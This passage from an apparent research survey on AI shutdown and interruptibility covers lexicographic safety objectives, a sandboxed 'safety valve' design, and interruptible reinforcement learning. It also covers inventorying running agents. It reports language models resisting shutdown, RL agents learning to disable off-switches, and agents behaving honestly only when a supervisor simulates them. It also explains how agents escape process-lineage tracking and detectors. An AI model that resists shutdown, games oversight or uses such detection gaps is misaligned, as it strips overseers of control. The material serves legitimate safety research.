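| Deference | Waiting for the human's decision | -1 to 1 | 43 |
| Switch access | Leaving the switch as it would be if the agent did nothing | -1 to 0 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | -1 to 1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Avoiding changes that close off other goals | -1 to 0 | 21 |
| Task | Doing the job | -10 to 10 | 1 |

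The agent waits because acting without waiting would lose it more points than it could gain. It would lose 2 × 43 = 86 points on deference and gain at most 85 elsewhere (44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 20 on the task). It can't gain anything on switch access, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was.

Nayebi's first theorem proves that, in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid lasting side effects, and then to do the task as well as those rules permit. This holds whatever the agent and the human each know, which rules out the reversals Garber and colleagues found, where telling the human more makes the agent wait less.

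The guarantee of obedience also holds however bad the human's judgement is, so a self-driving car built this way would wait for permission even from a toddler in the back seat. Nayebi proves that an obedient agent can still leave people worse off on average. To rule this out, he assumes a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

The weights are finite, so the argument of Benavoli and colleagues applies to them. Nayebi avoids it in a single round by capping the task's score. If that score could range from -11 to 11, the agent might gain 87 points by not waiting, and the guarantee would fail unless the designer also raised the weights.

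The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its scores exactly and plans perfectly. A second theorem allows for errors in both. The chance of a violation is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned scores. The constant is 7/3 for the weights above. With perfect planning, keeping the bound below 1% requires the total score to be accurate to about 0.001 on a scale of nearly 200 points. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

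A third theorem extends the result to many rounds, where the agent may gain later rewards by breaking a rule now. Nayebi handles this by discounting future rounds, and his conditions imply a very steep discount. If each round counts for γ times the one before, every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 - γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum score. The smallest margin is no larger than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 - γ) must be less than 1. This means γ must be below 1/9.

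Such an agent is very impatient. It would give up 50 facts now only for more than 450 at the next step, whereas the agent in Thornley's example would do so for 101. Nayebi's proof is therefore subject to Thornley's tradeoff between patience and ease of shutdown, although a better proof might work for a more patient agent.

Errors also weaken the guarantee far more over many rounds. The bound on the chance of any violation includes a factor that grows at least ninefold with each round and exceeds 400 million after ten. Unless the errors are tiny, the bound is then larger than 1 and guarantees nothing, even if actual violations are rare.

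The same theorem covers agents that create other agents. Nayebi defines creating a sub-agent so that the new agent receives the same five heads as its parent. This would have helped with the wholesaler's twelve sub-agents, but not with the restart job. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent altered after its creation will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He doesn't offer the design as a ready-made solution for current language models, and how to learn the five scores in practice is still an open question.

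### An agent whose main goal is to be off

Thornley aims for an agent that neither avoids nor seeks shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an agent whose primary goal is to be off. Doing the work people want from it is a secondary goal, which it pursues if it can't achieve the first. *The Veto Variable* singles out this kind of design as the only one that makes human intervention something the agent seeks.

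Such an agent would switch itself off before doing any work, so Conitzer makes the shutdown button hard to reach. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted environments that a program isn't supposed to leave. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the button lies just outside it.

The designer builds the inner sandbox so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it. For instance, visiting a certain public web page could shut the agent down. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the internet would go there immediately. A less capable agent couldn't reach the page, so its best option would be to do its task.

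An advantage of this design over deference is that people don't have to notice the danger. People may misjudge an agent, or find it too profitable to switch off. Here the agent detects the danger itself, and has a strong incentive to do it well.

The main objection is that the agent may find some other way to be off. Conitzer mentions that it might blow up the world, or create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. An office agent could more easily misbehave until somebody stops it. In the wholesaler's office, an employee ended the orchestrator's process because of demands for ten times what customers owed, so an agent that wanted to be off could succeed by making such demands.

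Conitzer's answer is to make the button quicker and easier than anything else the agent could try, and to tell the agent that this is the preferred way. That requires the designer to think of every dangerous ability in advance. It is one of four assumptions in his informal proof that developers using the method would never create a dangerous AI:

- Every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level at which the agent can already escape the inner sandbox.
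- Developers test an agent between those two levels before they build anything more capable.
- That agent does escape, and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building more capable agents.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and the last may be the hardest to believe. A company that has spent heavily on a model that switches itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time it does, the model will be more capable and more dangerous by the time it switches itself off.

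The valve could also open too late, because an agent might work for years before it finds a way to the button, and by then people may depend on it. Conitzer therefore suggests puzzles that an agent will either solve at once or never solve. He presents the valve as an addition to other safety methods, which could still make the agent's secondary goal safer.

### How often language models resist

Developers usually train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. This training combines everything into a single learned score, which gives accepting shutdown no separate priority. Tests of these models therefore measure how they behave without any of the designs above.

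Thorstad reports that in engineered tests of thirteen models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. These were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025.

Instructions made a large difference to how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other one lowered its rate to 2%. That is more or less a lexicographic rule written in English. It worked well, but a rule with absolute priority should have lowered the rate to zero.

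The models didn't reliably follow the intended order of priority either. Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's instructions. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models in these tests were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

Thorstad thinks the results are weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The tests used a single task, and nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on. He adds that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, but this is true only of the results after users had told the models to allow shutdown. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted.

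His best evidence comes from a 2025 follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind. Resistance in the three leading models they tested disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when they gave the reason for the shutdown. Some of the original resistance may therefore have been confusion about whether to finish the task or stop.

This is reassuring about the models' motives, but less so for an operator in a hurry. The employee who saw the invoices at 17:40 would probably have typed something short, without explaining how to comply or why. An agent can keep running because it is confused, not only because it prefers to stay on, so there is good reason to have a stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

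Testing on many different tasks would help show how common the problem is. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any trajectory, the record of steps an agent takes, into a shutdown test.

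## Interrupting agents that learn from one another

Shutdown tests like those above measure how an agent behaves after training. If an agent is still learning, each stop becomes part of its experience and can change what it does next. When several agents learn side by side, one can also learn from the times people stop another.

The theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward.

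### How a stop changes what an agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the owner cares more about the outdoor job. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it no reward. The robot learns from these shutdowns as if they were part of the job. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5 at most, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes.

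An agent can also be biased towards being switched off, as in Thornley's first theorem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent expecting a negative reward gains by being switched off. For example, a robot that loses a point for every minute of a hopeless task would learn to seek shutdown.

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that learns neither habit, so it should learn as if the stop had never happened. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a stop is useful evidence about what the human wants. Orseau and Armstrong's approach makes sense only because they assume the designer has already specified the right reward. If the reward is wrong, the agent learns nothing from being stopped, and somebody has to correct the reward separately.

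### Safe interruptibility for one learner

Orseau and Armstrong's method temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour. It has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, takes the history so far and decides whether to call for an interruption, for example when a robot nears a cliff or an operator sends a signal.
- The interruption policy is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back or standing still.
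- The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the agent obeys the call.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own policy. θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, because a robot that always stepped back from the cliff might never discover that the best route runs along the edge.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 in a way that still lets the agent's own policy become optimal in the long run. "Optimal" here means optimal if nobody ever interrupts the agent again.

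This definition allows an agent to ignore some stop commands, which is awkward for controller override. θ is the probability that the agent obeys when somebody presses the button, and one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove adequate is θ = 1 - c/ln(t), where t is the number of steps so far. With c set to 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of stop commands after a million steps and almost 5% after a billion. A smaller c makes it more obedient but slows its exploration. Anyone who needs every stop to work from the start has to give up this guarantee about learning, or do the learning somewhere that a missed stop is harmless.

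### Why the choice of algorithm matters

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates called Q-values. Each is the total reward the agent expects from taking a certain action in a certain state, with later rewards discounted. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value available in the next state)

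Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (Q-value of the next action taken)

Here γ is the discount factor. If an operator interrupts the next step, Sarsa's target includes the interruption, while Q-learning's target still uses the best action the agent could have taken.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two rooms. An agent in the first room can stay there and earn 0.9 per step, or move back and forth between the rooms and earn 1 per step. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so moving is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an operator interrupts the agent in the second room at least half the time, and the agent earns nothing for that step, moving is worth at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.75, even if every later step earns the full 1. Sarsa learns to stay in the first room, where the operator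 never interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move.

Q-learning qualifies only if the number of states is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. Its random exploration must also fade, so that it eventually acts on what it has learned. Sarsa qualifies under similar conditions if its target is changed slightly to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

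Leike and colleagues tested two more powerful algorithms in a small simulated warehouse. The agent had to pass through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it could take a longer path and step on a button that disabled the interruptions. An algorithm called A2C learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow needed an accurate record of what happened during interruptions, so the researchers first had to change its code to learn from the move the agent actually made instead of the one it had proposed.

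Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa and A2C) or can learn about another one ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that this distinction doesn't predict the result. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but the modified one ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does, while the ordinary one disabled the switch in their tests. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that score best, also disabled it.

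In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa, which had left the switch alone, drank the whisky because they treated the random moves as interruptions to ignore. The two algorithms that had disabled the switch avoided it.

Langlois and Everitt also tested oversight. An agent could earn 2 points by doing a real task honestly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent lost 3 points. Q-learning agents kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that get caught arguably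 preferable, since they reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

### Two cars on a narrow road

When several agents learn together, choosing the right algorithm for each may not be enough to make them safely interruptible. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with an example of two self-driving cars. Adam's car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses reward for driving too close to the car in front. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast and keep a safe distance.

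Adam, however, often takes the controls and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's car gets a reward of 10 for a minute of fast driving, 4 for a minute behind a braking car, and a penalty of 1 for driving too close. If Adam brakes half the time when he has room, keeping a safe distance earns an average of 7 and following closely earns 9, so Bob's car learns to follow closely.

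Then it snows, and Adam needs to slow down before a bend. His brakes work and his car would obey him, so controller override is intact in the narrow sense, but he is afraid to brake and can no longer do so safely. Bob has never interrupted his own car, so nobody would find the problem by looking at how it responds to him.

El Mhamdi and colleagues add that Adam could deliberately teach Bob's car a dangerous habit by choosing when to brake. They therefore want a guarantee that holds no matter how the people who can interrupt the agents behave.

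### Keeping interruptions out of the learning

The definition for one learner no longer works here, because the best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives, and both are changing. The two may never settle on a best policy at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which concerns each step of learning instead of the final result. It has two conditions:

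1. **Infinite exploration.** θ can rise to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. **Updates that don't depend on interruptions.** Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new Q-value is the same whatever θ is.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(new Q | current Qs, state, action, θ) = P(new Q | current Qs, state, action)

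The first condition can be met even when the agents explore too rarely for practical use. Suppose operators try to interrupt all of the wholesaler's twelve sub-agents at every step, using the schedule 1 - 1/ln(t). After a million steps, the chance that all twelve follow their own policies at once is about 1 in 50 trillion. Added up over unlimited steps, such chances can still guarantee infinitely many explorations. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed their schedules for this worst case and expect that θ could rise faster in practice.

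The second condition doesn't rule out every influence of interruptions either. Interruptions can push the agents into some states more often than others. If the group could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may affect which one it reaches.

To meet the second condition, El Mhamdi and colleagues use what they call a neutral learning rule. The rule must not refer to θ, and the data it learns from must not depend on θ once the state, the Q-values and all the agents' actions are known. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include a next action that an operator may have imposed.

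Neutrality is enough for joint action learners, which see what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. Bob's car would have one estimate for keeping its distance while Adam brakes and another for keeping its distance while Adam drives on. Adam's interruptions change how often each combination occurs, but not what happens when it does.

One problem is that the table grows very quickly. With twelve agents and ten actions each, it needs a trillion entries for every state. The other is that an agent still has to choose its own action, which may involve predicting what the others will do. If Bob's car predicts Adam's braking from his past behaviour, the interruptions influence its driving again, even though they don't affect its estimates. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the definition would have to cover such predictions too.

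### Why independent learners fail

Many systems use independent learners instead, which keep estimates only for their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning fails the second condition for these learners, using a simple game based on the "penalty game" from earlier research. The game has one state and two agents, A and B. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. An interruption forces A to choose 0 and B to choose 1, and operators call for one at every step.

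Suppose B currently prefers 1 and explores 20% of the time by picking an action at random. If A chooses 0, it earns the reward only if B also chooses 0. For that to happen, B must escape interruption, explore, and happen to pick 0. The probability is

(1 - θ) × 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 × (1 - θ)

Without interruptions, the chance that A is rewarded for choosing 0 is 10%. When θ is 0.9, it is 1%. If A's estimate for choosing 0 is 0.4 and each new result counts for half, the estimate rises to 0.7 with probability 10% in the first case and 1% in the second, and otherwise falls to 0.2. Interrupting B therefore changes what A learns about its own action, but A observes only that choosing 0 has become less rewarding.

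This confusion does little harm in the game, because the agents can earn just as much by both choosing 1. But it would be dangerous for Bob's car, which cannot detect that Adam's braking is slowing the traffic.

### Removing interrupted experience

For independent learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose pruning interrupted steps from the agents' training data. At the end of each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether anyone interrupted any of the agents during it. If so, they all discard the step. Independent learners then meet both conditions if their learning rule is neutral and they explore enough.

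In the game above, pruning gives these results when operators interrupt each agent independently with probability θ:

| θ | Chance that 0 pays, all steps | Chance that 0 pays, kept steps | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |

The estimate is right in every row, but the agents may have very little experience left to learn from, and larger groups lose more of it. If operators interrupt each agent in only 5% of steps, a group of twelve keeps 54% of its experience and a group of a hundred keeps 0.6%.

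Pruning can make matters worse if it deletes whole runs because they were interrupted, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows. In its example, ignoring the discount, one option is worth 1/2. The other is worth 1/3 on average, because it sometimes leads to a bad state, but 2/3 when it doesn't. If an operator interrupts every run that reaches the bad state and the designer deletes those runs, the second option appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent prefers it and gets interrupted more often.

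The method of El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this because it discards single steps, and because their model assumes that an interruption depends on the situation before the step, not on its outcome. That is a strong assumption, since people often stop an agent because they have just seen a bad result. If the wholesaler deleted every run that an employee had stopped, it would delete the evidence that demanding ten times too much goes badly.

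Developers of language models face a similar choice when a training run hits a limit on time or length. They can count the unfinished run as a failure or leave it out. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage in which such limits cut off about 40% of responses at first, so leaving them out would remove much of the data. *SWE-Master* (2026) left out unfinished runs when training a coding agent, because an earlier project had found that this made training more stable, but performance steadily declined and training eventually collapsed. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the limits are automatic and the learning algorithms are different, but it is a reason to test pruning before relying on it.

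Another approach is to hide the interruption from the agent. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps collecting reward as before. If the agent sends e-mail and queries other companies' systems, the simulation would have to produce convincing replies.

### The agents have to detect the stop

Detectability usually means that the controller has to find the agents, but pruning also requires the agents' learning process to detect the controller. Every agent has to receive the signal at every step, including when somebody else's agent is being stopped. For example, when Adam takes the wheel of his car, Bob's car has to receive the signal, even if a different company made Adam's car.

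El Mhamdi and colleagues consider it realistic to tell agents about each interruption, because agents already receive a reward and a new state at each step, and the signal could arrive the same way. That is fair for agents in one training system, but signalling would be much harder for agents that belong to different firms, because the firms would have to tell one another about every interruption.

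Missed interruptions matter most when interruptions are common. Suppose operators interrupt only B, in 90 steps out of 100, and the signal misses one interruption in ten. A then keeps the 10 normal steps and 9 interrupted ones, and its estimate of how often 0 earns a reward falls from 10% to about 5%. If operators interrupt B in only 5 steps out of 100, the same signal has almost no effect on the estimate.

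The signal also has to be accurate. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier work assumed an agent perceives its surroundings perfectly. They show that when an adversary can interfere, designers have to trade off the agent's chance of learning the best policy against its chance of escaping a danger the adversary has created.

### Planners and models that have stopped learning

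These theorems apply to agents that learn from tables of estimates, and few modern agents do. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks as an open question, and warn that a network may learn too much from the states that interruptions push it into. Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure whether all algorithms that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. This gap is serious because developers commonly train language-model agents with such algorithms.

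The theory also leaves out most agents that plan ahead. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one ideal planner can be safely interruptible, but only on average over time and in environments without randomness, and no computer could run that planner. They also prove that an agent that plans for the highest reward and accounts for future interruptions is not safely interruptible in general. In the two-room example, such an agent stays in the first room. A language model can get information about the off-switch from its instructions or other text, even if it has never been stopped.

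They also don't solve the problem of scheduled interruptions. If an operator stops an agent every night at 2 a.m., the agent should accept this but also prepare for it, for instance by not starting a long job at 1:55. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it can't prepare this way.

Most deployed language models don't learn from each use, so stopping one doesn't change the model. The second condition therefore holds trivially, but that gives no assurance about what the model learned in training. The rest of the agent can still adapt in ways that no theorem about Q-values rules out. For example, if an agent program saves a note that its last run ended when it opened the accounts system, the next run may read the note and take another route.

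Interruptions can also cause trouble after the agent resumes. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines this in simulated drones that had finished training. Each drone steered around other aircraft using a running memory of what it had observed. When a pilot or safety system temporarily took over, the memory kept updating on the results of manoeuvres the drone hadn't chosen. After the drone regained control, the disturbed memory led to worse choices, which disturbed it further and made collisions more likely. Conrad and colleagues tried three designs that feed information about the interruption into the memory. The best reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% without making the drone worse at uninterrupted flights.

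The three designs depend on a signal, as pruning does, but they use it to keep track of what happened, whereas pruning discards that information. A language-model agent may need something similar. If an employee pauses it, corrects forty invoices by hand and lets it continue, its conversation history still contains the old amounts.

The word "interruptibility" has acquired a broader meaning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls outside its reasoning that it can't tamper with. An agent can be interruptible in this sense and still learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it, while a Q-learner with no off-switch can satisfy the 2016 definition's requirements on learning. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong but also calls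 for a safe way to resume after a mistaken stop and a reliable record of every process an agent has started or delegated to other agents.

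## Finding the agents that are running

To stop a group of agents, a controller needs a list of where each one runs and who is responsible for it, which security teams call an inventory. Detectability involves both finding the agents, which the inventory covers, and recognising harm.

Ownership can be the hardest entry to fill in. After Hugging Face stopped the intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to inventory all their agents and give each one's workload its own identity. Without that preparation, the controller has to piece the list together from records that different parties keep for other purposes.

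### Which program started which

An operating system records which program started each running process. The machine's administrator can almost instantly trace these records from parent to child, a chain called the process lineage. At the wholesaler, the lineage would lead from the orchestrator to all twelve sub-agents if somebody looked before ending the orchestrator.

Waiting until later to trace where a process came from may be too late, because the link is lost when its parent exits. *MemMux* (2026) presents a tool for running many coding agents side by side, and tested this with a program that started a second process, which started a third and then exited. The operating system reassigned the third process to init, the ancestor of all the others, so the record no longer showed where it had come from. In another test, each agent had one child process. Killing only the agents' own processes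 left every child running, whether there was one agent or ten. Both the new tool and tmux, an ordinary terminal program, cleaned up all the children.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, deliberately broke the chain of parent processes while testing a detector for unapproved agents on Windows computers. A coding agent was running their experiment, so the detector correctly attributed one of the test processes to it. To keep this out of the results, they launched every test program through a starter that exited at once, so the detector could find no running ancestor process. An agent that launches its helpers in the same way will also break the chain, whether or not anybody intends it.

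Lineage also misses work that one program leaves for another. The 18:00 letters trace back to the server's scheduler, not to the orchestrator that wrote the job. *AgentSight* (2025) links an agent's exchanges with its model to what then happens on the machine. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that this fails when the action comes later or from an unrelated process. Their tool labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange affects. If an unrelated process later uses a labelled file, the label can pass to that process too. The tool slowed the system by less than 8% on average. However, it has to be in place before the agent acts, and it reads the decrypted traffic between agent and model, which may contain anything the user has typed.

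The agent program's own log is a weaker source, because scripts the agent writes and processes it leaves in the background may never appear there, as *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes. Some programs do record which session started which. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes one that gives every session a permanent identifier and records its parent's. Sessions keep running when the user disconnects. Inactive sessions can resume from saved state, but a list of running processes would omit them.

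### Logins, gateways and model calls

Whenever an agent logs in to a service, the service can record which credential it used. Many companies also send agents' requests through a gateway, a server that checks and logs them. These logs can cover agents on machines that the company doesn't administer, but they miss agents that need no login or take another route. How well the logs identify agents also depends on how the company hands out credentials. If twelve sub-agents share an employee's login, the logs attribute all their activity to that employee. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, also quoted by IT Brew, recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it.

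Credentials don't link an agent's activity across services. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an access token works at one service, so it can't show that the same agent is active at another, or which agent created a given sub-agent. Internet addresses don't reliably link this activity either, because they change and several users may share one.

The model provider's inference records (logs of requests to the model) can reveal agents that process lineage has lost, because an orphaned sub-agent still has to call its model and each call arrives under some account. These records miss agents that run a model on their own hardware. If an agent goes through an aggregator, a company that resells access to many models, the provider may see only the aggregator. Requests also don't correspond neatly to agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues,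 2024) gives the example of a user who combines two of a provider's chat sessions into a third system on their own computer, where the provider can't detect it.

Compute records, such as processor use and cloud bills, can reveal a model running on a company's own or rented machines. The cloud company or the owner of the hardware holds these records. They are a poor way to count agents because one machine may process requests from several agents in a single batch. Neither kind of record would reveal the wholesaler's 02:00 job, which copies a file without calling a model.

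### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier is meant to connect these scattered records. The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues gives one to each instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. The identifier is a unique string. The company running the agent can attach other information to it, such as past incidents and the identifiers of any instances that the agent instance created or came from. Identifying only the model would not be specific enough, because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently and only one may need stopping.

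Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums, shops and search services with requests. Each service can revoke the access token it gave the agent, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If the agent has an identifier, all the services can report the same instance to the company running it, which can then shut it down. Links between parent agents and their sub-agents would also let an investigator trace one of the wholesaler's letters to the sub-agent that wrote it, and then to the orchestrator and the other eleven sub-agents.

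This works only if nobody can alter an identifier, forge one or attach someone else's to their own agent. Digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they can't restore a missing link, such as the one lost when a user copies an old conversation into a new session by hand.

An identifier is more useful if people can look it up. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, with entries for the underlying model and the human operator. A controller could use it to find out whom to contact about a system, but it doesn't list the copies that are running. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers every stage of a delegation from one agent to another.

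### What scans of one laptop found

An organisation that has no identifiers for its agents can still search its machines for them. Canale and Soulis built a detector that checks running processes, network connections, installed software and settings. They compared it with two rules that look only for a program that both holds a web connection and runs commands. The test used twelve synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, three of which ran the same scripts as agents but contacted services unrelated to AI.

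Both rules flagged all three lookalikes and a routine software installation. The detector flagged none of the nine and found all twelve agents in most of its five runs. The conditions favoured the detector because each scan came seconds after an agent started and the researchers had corrected it after seeing earlier results. In harder cases, it missed an agent that reached its model through an unfamiliar relay, one that had run for five seconds and exited, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

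Detection also depended on when the scans ran. One agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. Scans at random moments found it 15 times out of 40. In the main test, all five runs with administrator rights missed it because the scans and the agent's calls followed regular schedules that never coincided. Five scans at random moments would all miss such an agent only about one time in ten, so varying the schedule is an easy improvement.

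### Estimating how many are still missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. This method, capture-recapture, also works for scans. Suppose one scan finds 80 agents, a second finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The first scan found 48 of the second scan's 60, or 80%. If it found 80% of all agents too, the total is

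80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the scans found 80 + 60 - 48 = 92 different agents, so about 8 remain unseen. Chance can shift the estimated total a little. It would be 104 if the scans had 46 agents in common, and 96 if they had 50.

The calculation assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that an agent in one scan is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Agents that are hard to find break this assumption, because both scans tend to miss the same ones. These invented cases show how far the estimate can go wrong:

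| Case | First scan | Second scan | In common | Estimate | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scans, all agents equally visible | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, plus 50 agents that neither scan can find | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 | 150 |
| Half the agents easy to find, half hard | 60 | 60 | 45 | 80 | 100 |
| First case, but 8 of the matches go unrecognised | 80 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 100 |

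In the second case, the extra agents could all be inside virtual machines, and the scan results would contain no evidence of them. In the third, each scan finds 90% of the agents that are easy to find and 30% of the hard ones. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy agents, so the estimate is 5 unseen agents when there are really 25. The fourth case can occur when agents have no identifiers and the same agent appears under two names.

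Running the same scanner twice therefore proves little. Every method that Canale and Soulis compared missed the agent in the virtual machine. A laptop scan and a model provider's records should share fewer blind spots, but if each covers agents the other can't, too few agents will appear in both, and the estimate of the total will be too high. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous for a shutdown, because the controller may stop searching while agents are still running.

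The method also assumes that no agents start or finish between scans, and the total may be growing. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved tools in an organisation where people use agents to build tools, and some of those tools build others:

next month's tools = (1 - δ + σφ) × this month's tools + tools that people create with agents

Here δ is the share of tools that the organisation retires each month, φ is the share that can create further tools, and σ is how many each of those creates. If δ is 5% and σφ is 10%, the number of tools grows without limit. If δ rises to 15%, the total levels off, at ten tools per employee in the researchers' example. An organisation can retire only the tools it has found, apart from those that people abandon. The figures are illustrative, and the researchers know of no measurement of σ.

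### What developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of current products. It covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents, selected from 95 candidates as of 31 December 2025, and records 45 facts about each from public documents and demonstrations. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

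Websites would have trouble recognising many of these agents. Seven of the 30 publish stable names and internet addresses that a site can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Operators may not see much either, because 12 of the products offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

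Twenty of the 30 products in the index have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n run autonomously but have no documented way to do this. Some business platforms only let the operator stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any of these controls, so fewer than twenty products may have one that works. The index also counts each product once, however many agents it has running.

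A newer assessment, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), shows how little documents can establish. It used only code and documentation to rate 30 public agent projects on 40 capabilities, including whether a run can continue without limit. Its scale runs from 0 to 7, but a project can't score above 2 without evidence from actual runs. One project reached 2, seventeen reached 1, and the other twelve couldn't be placed. When the language-model judges were given different evidence about the same projects, only 11 of 22 ratings stayed the same.

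### Should identifiers be mandatory?

A developer who voluntarily adds identifiers to agents pays to do so, but most of the benefit goes to the services and investigators who read them, and that benefit is small until many agents carry identifiers. Requiring identifiers would solve this problem, and Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a requirement should begin with services where an agent can do the most damage, such as those that move large sums of money or contact people. They recommended limited trials instead of a universal rule. Agents without identifiers could still use services during these trials, perhaps with a cap on how much they could do.

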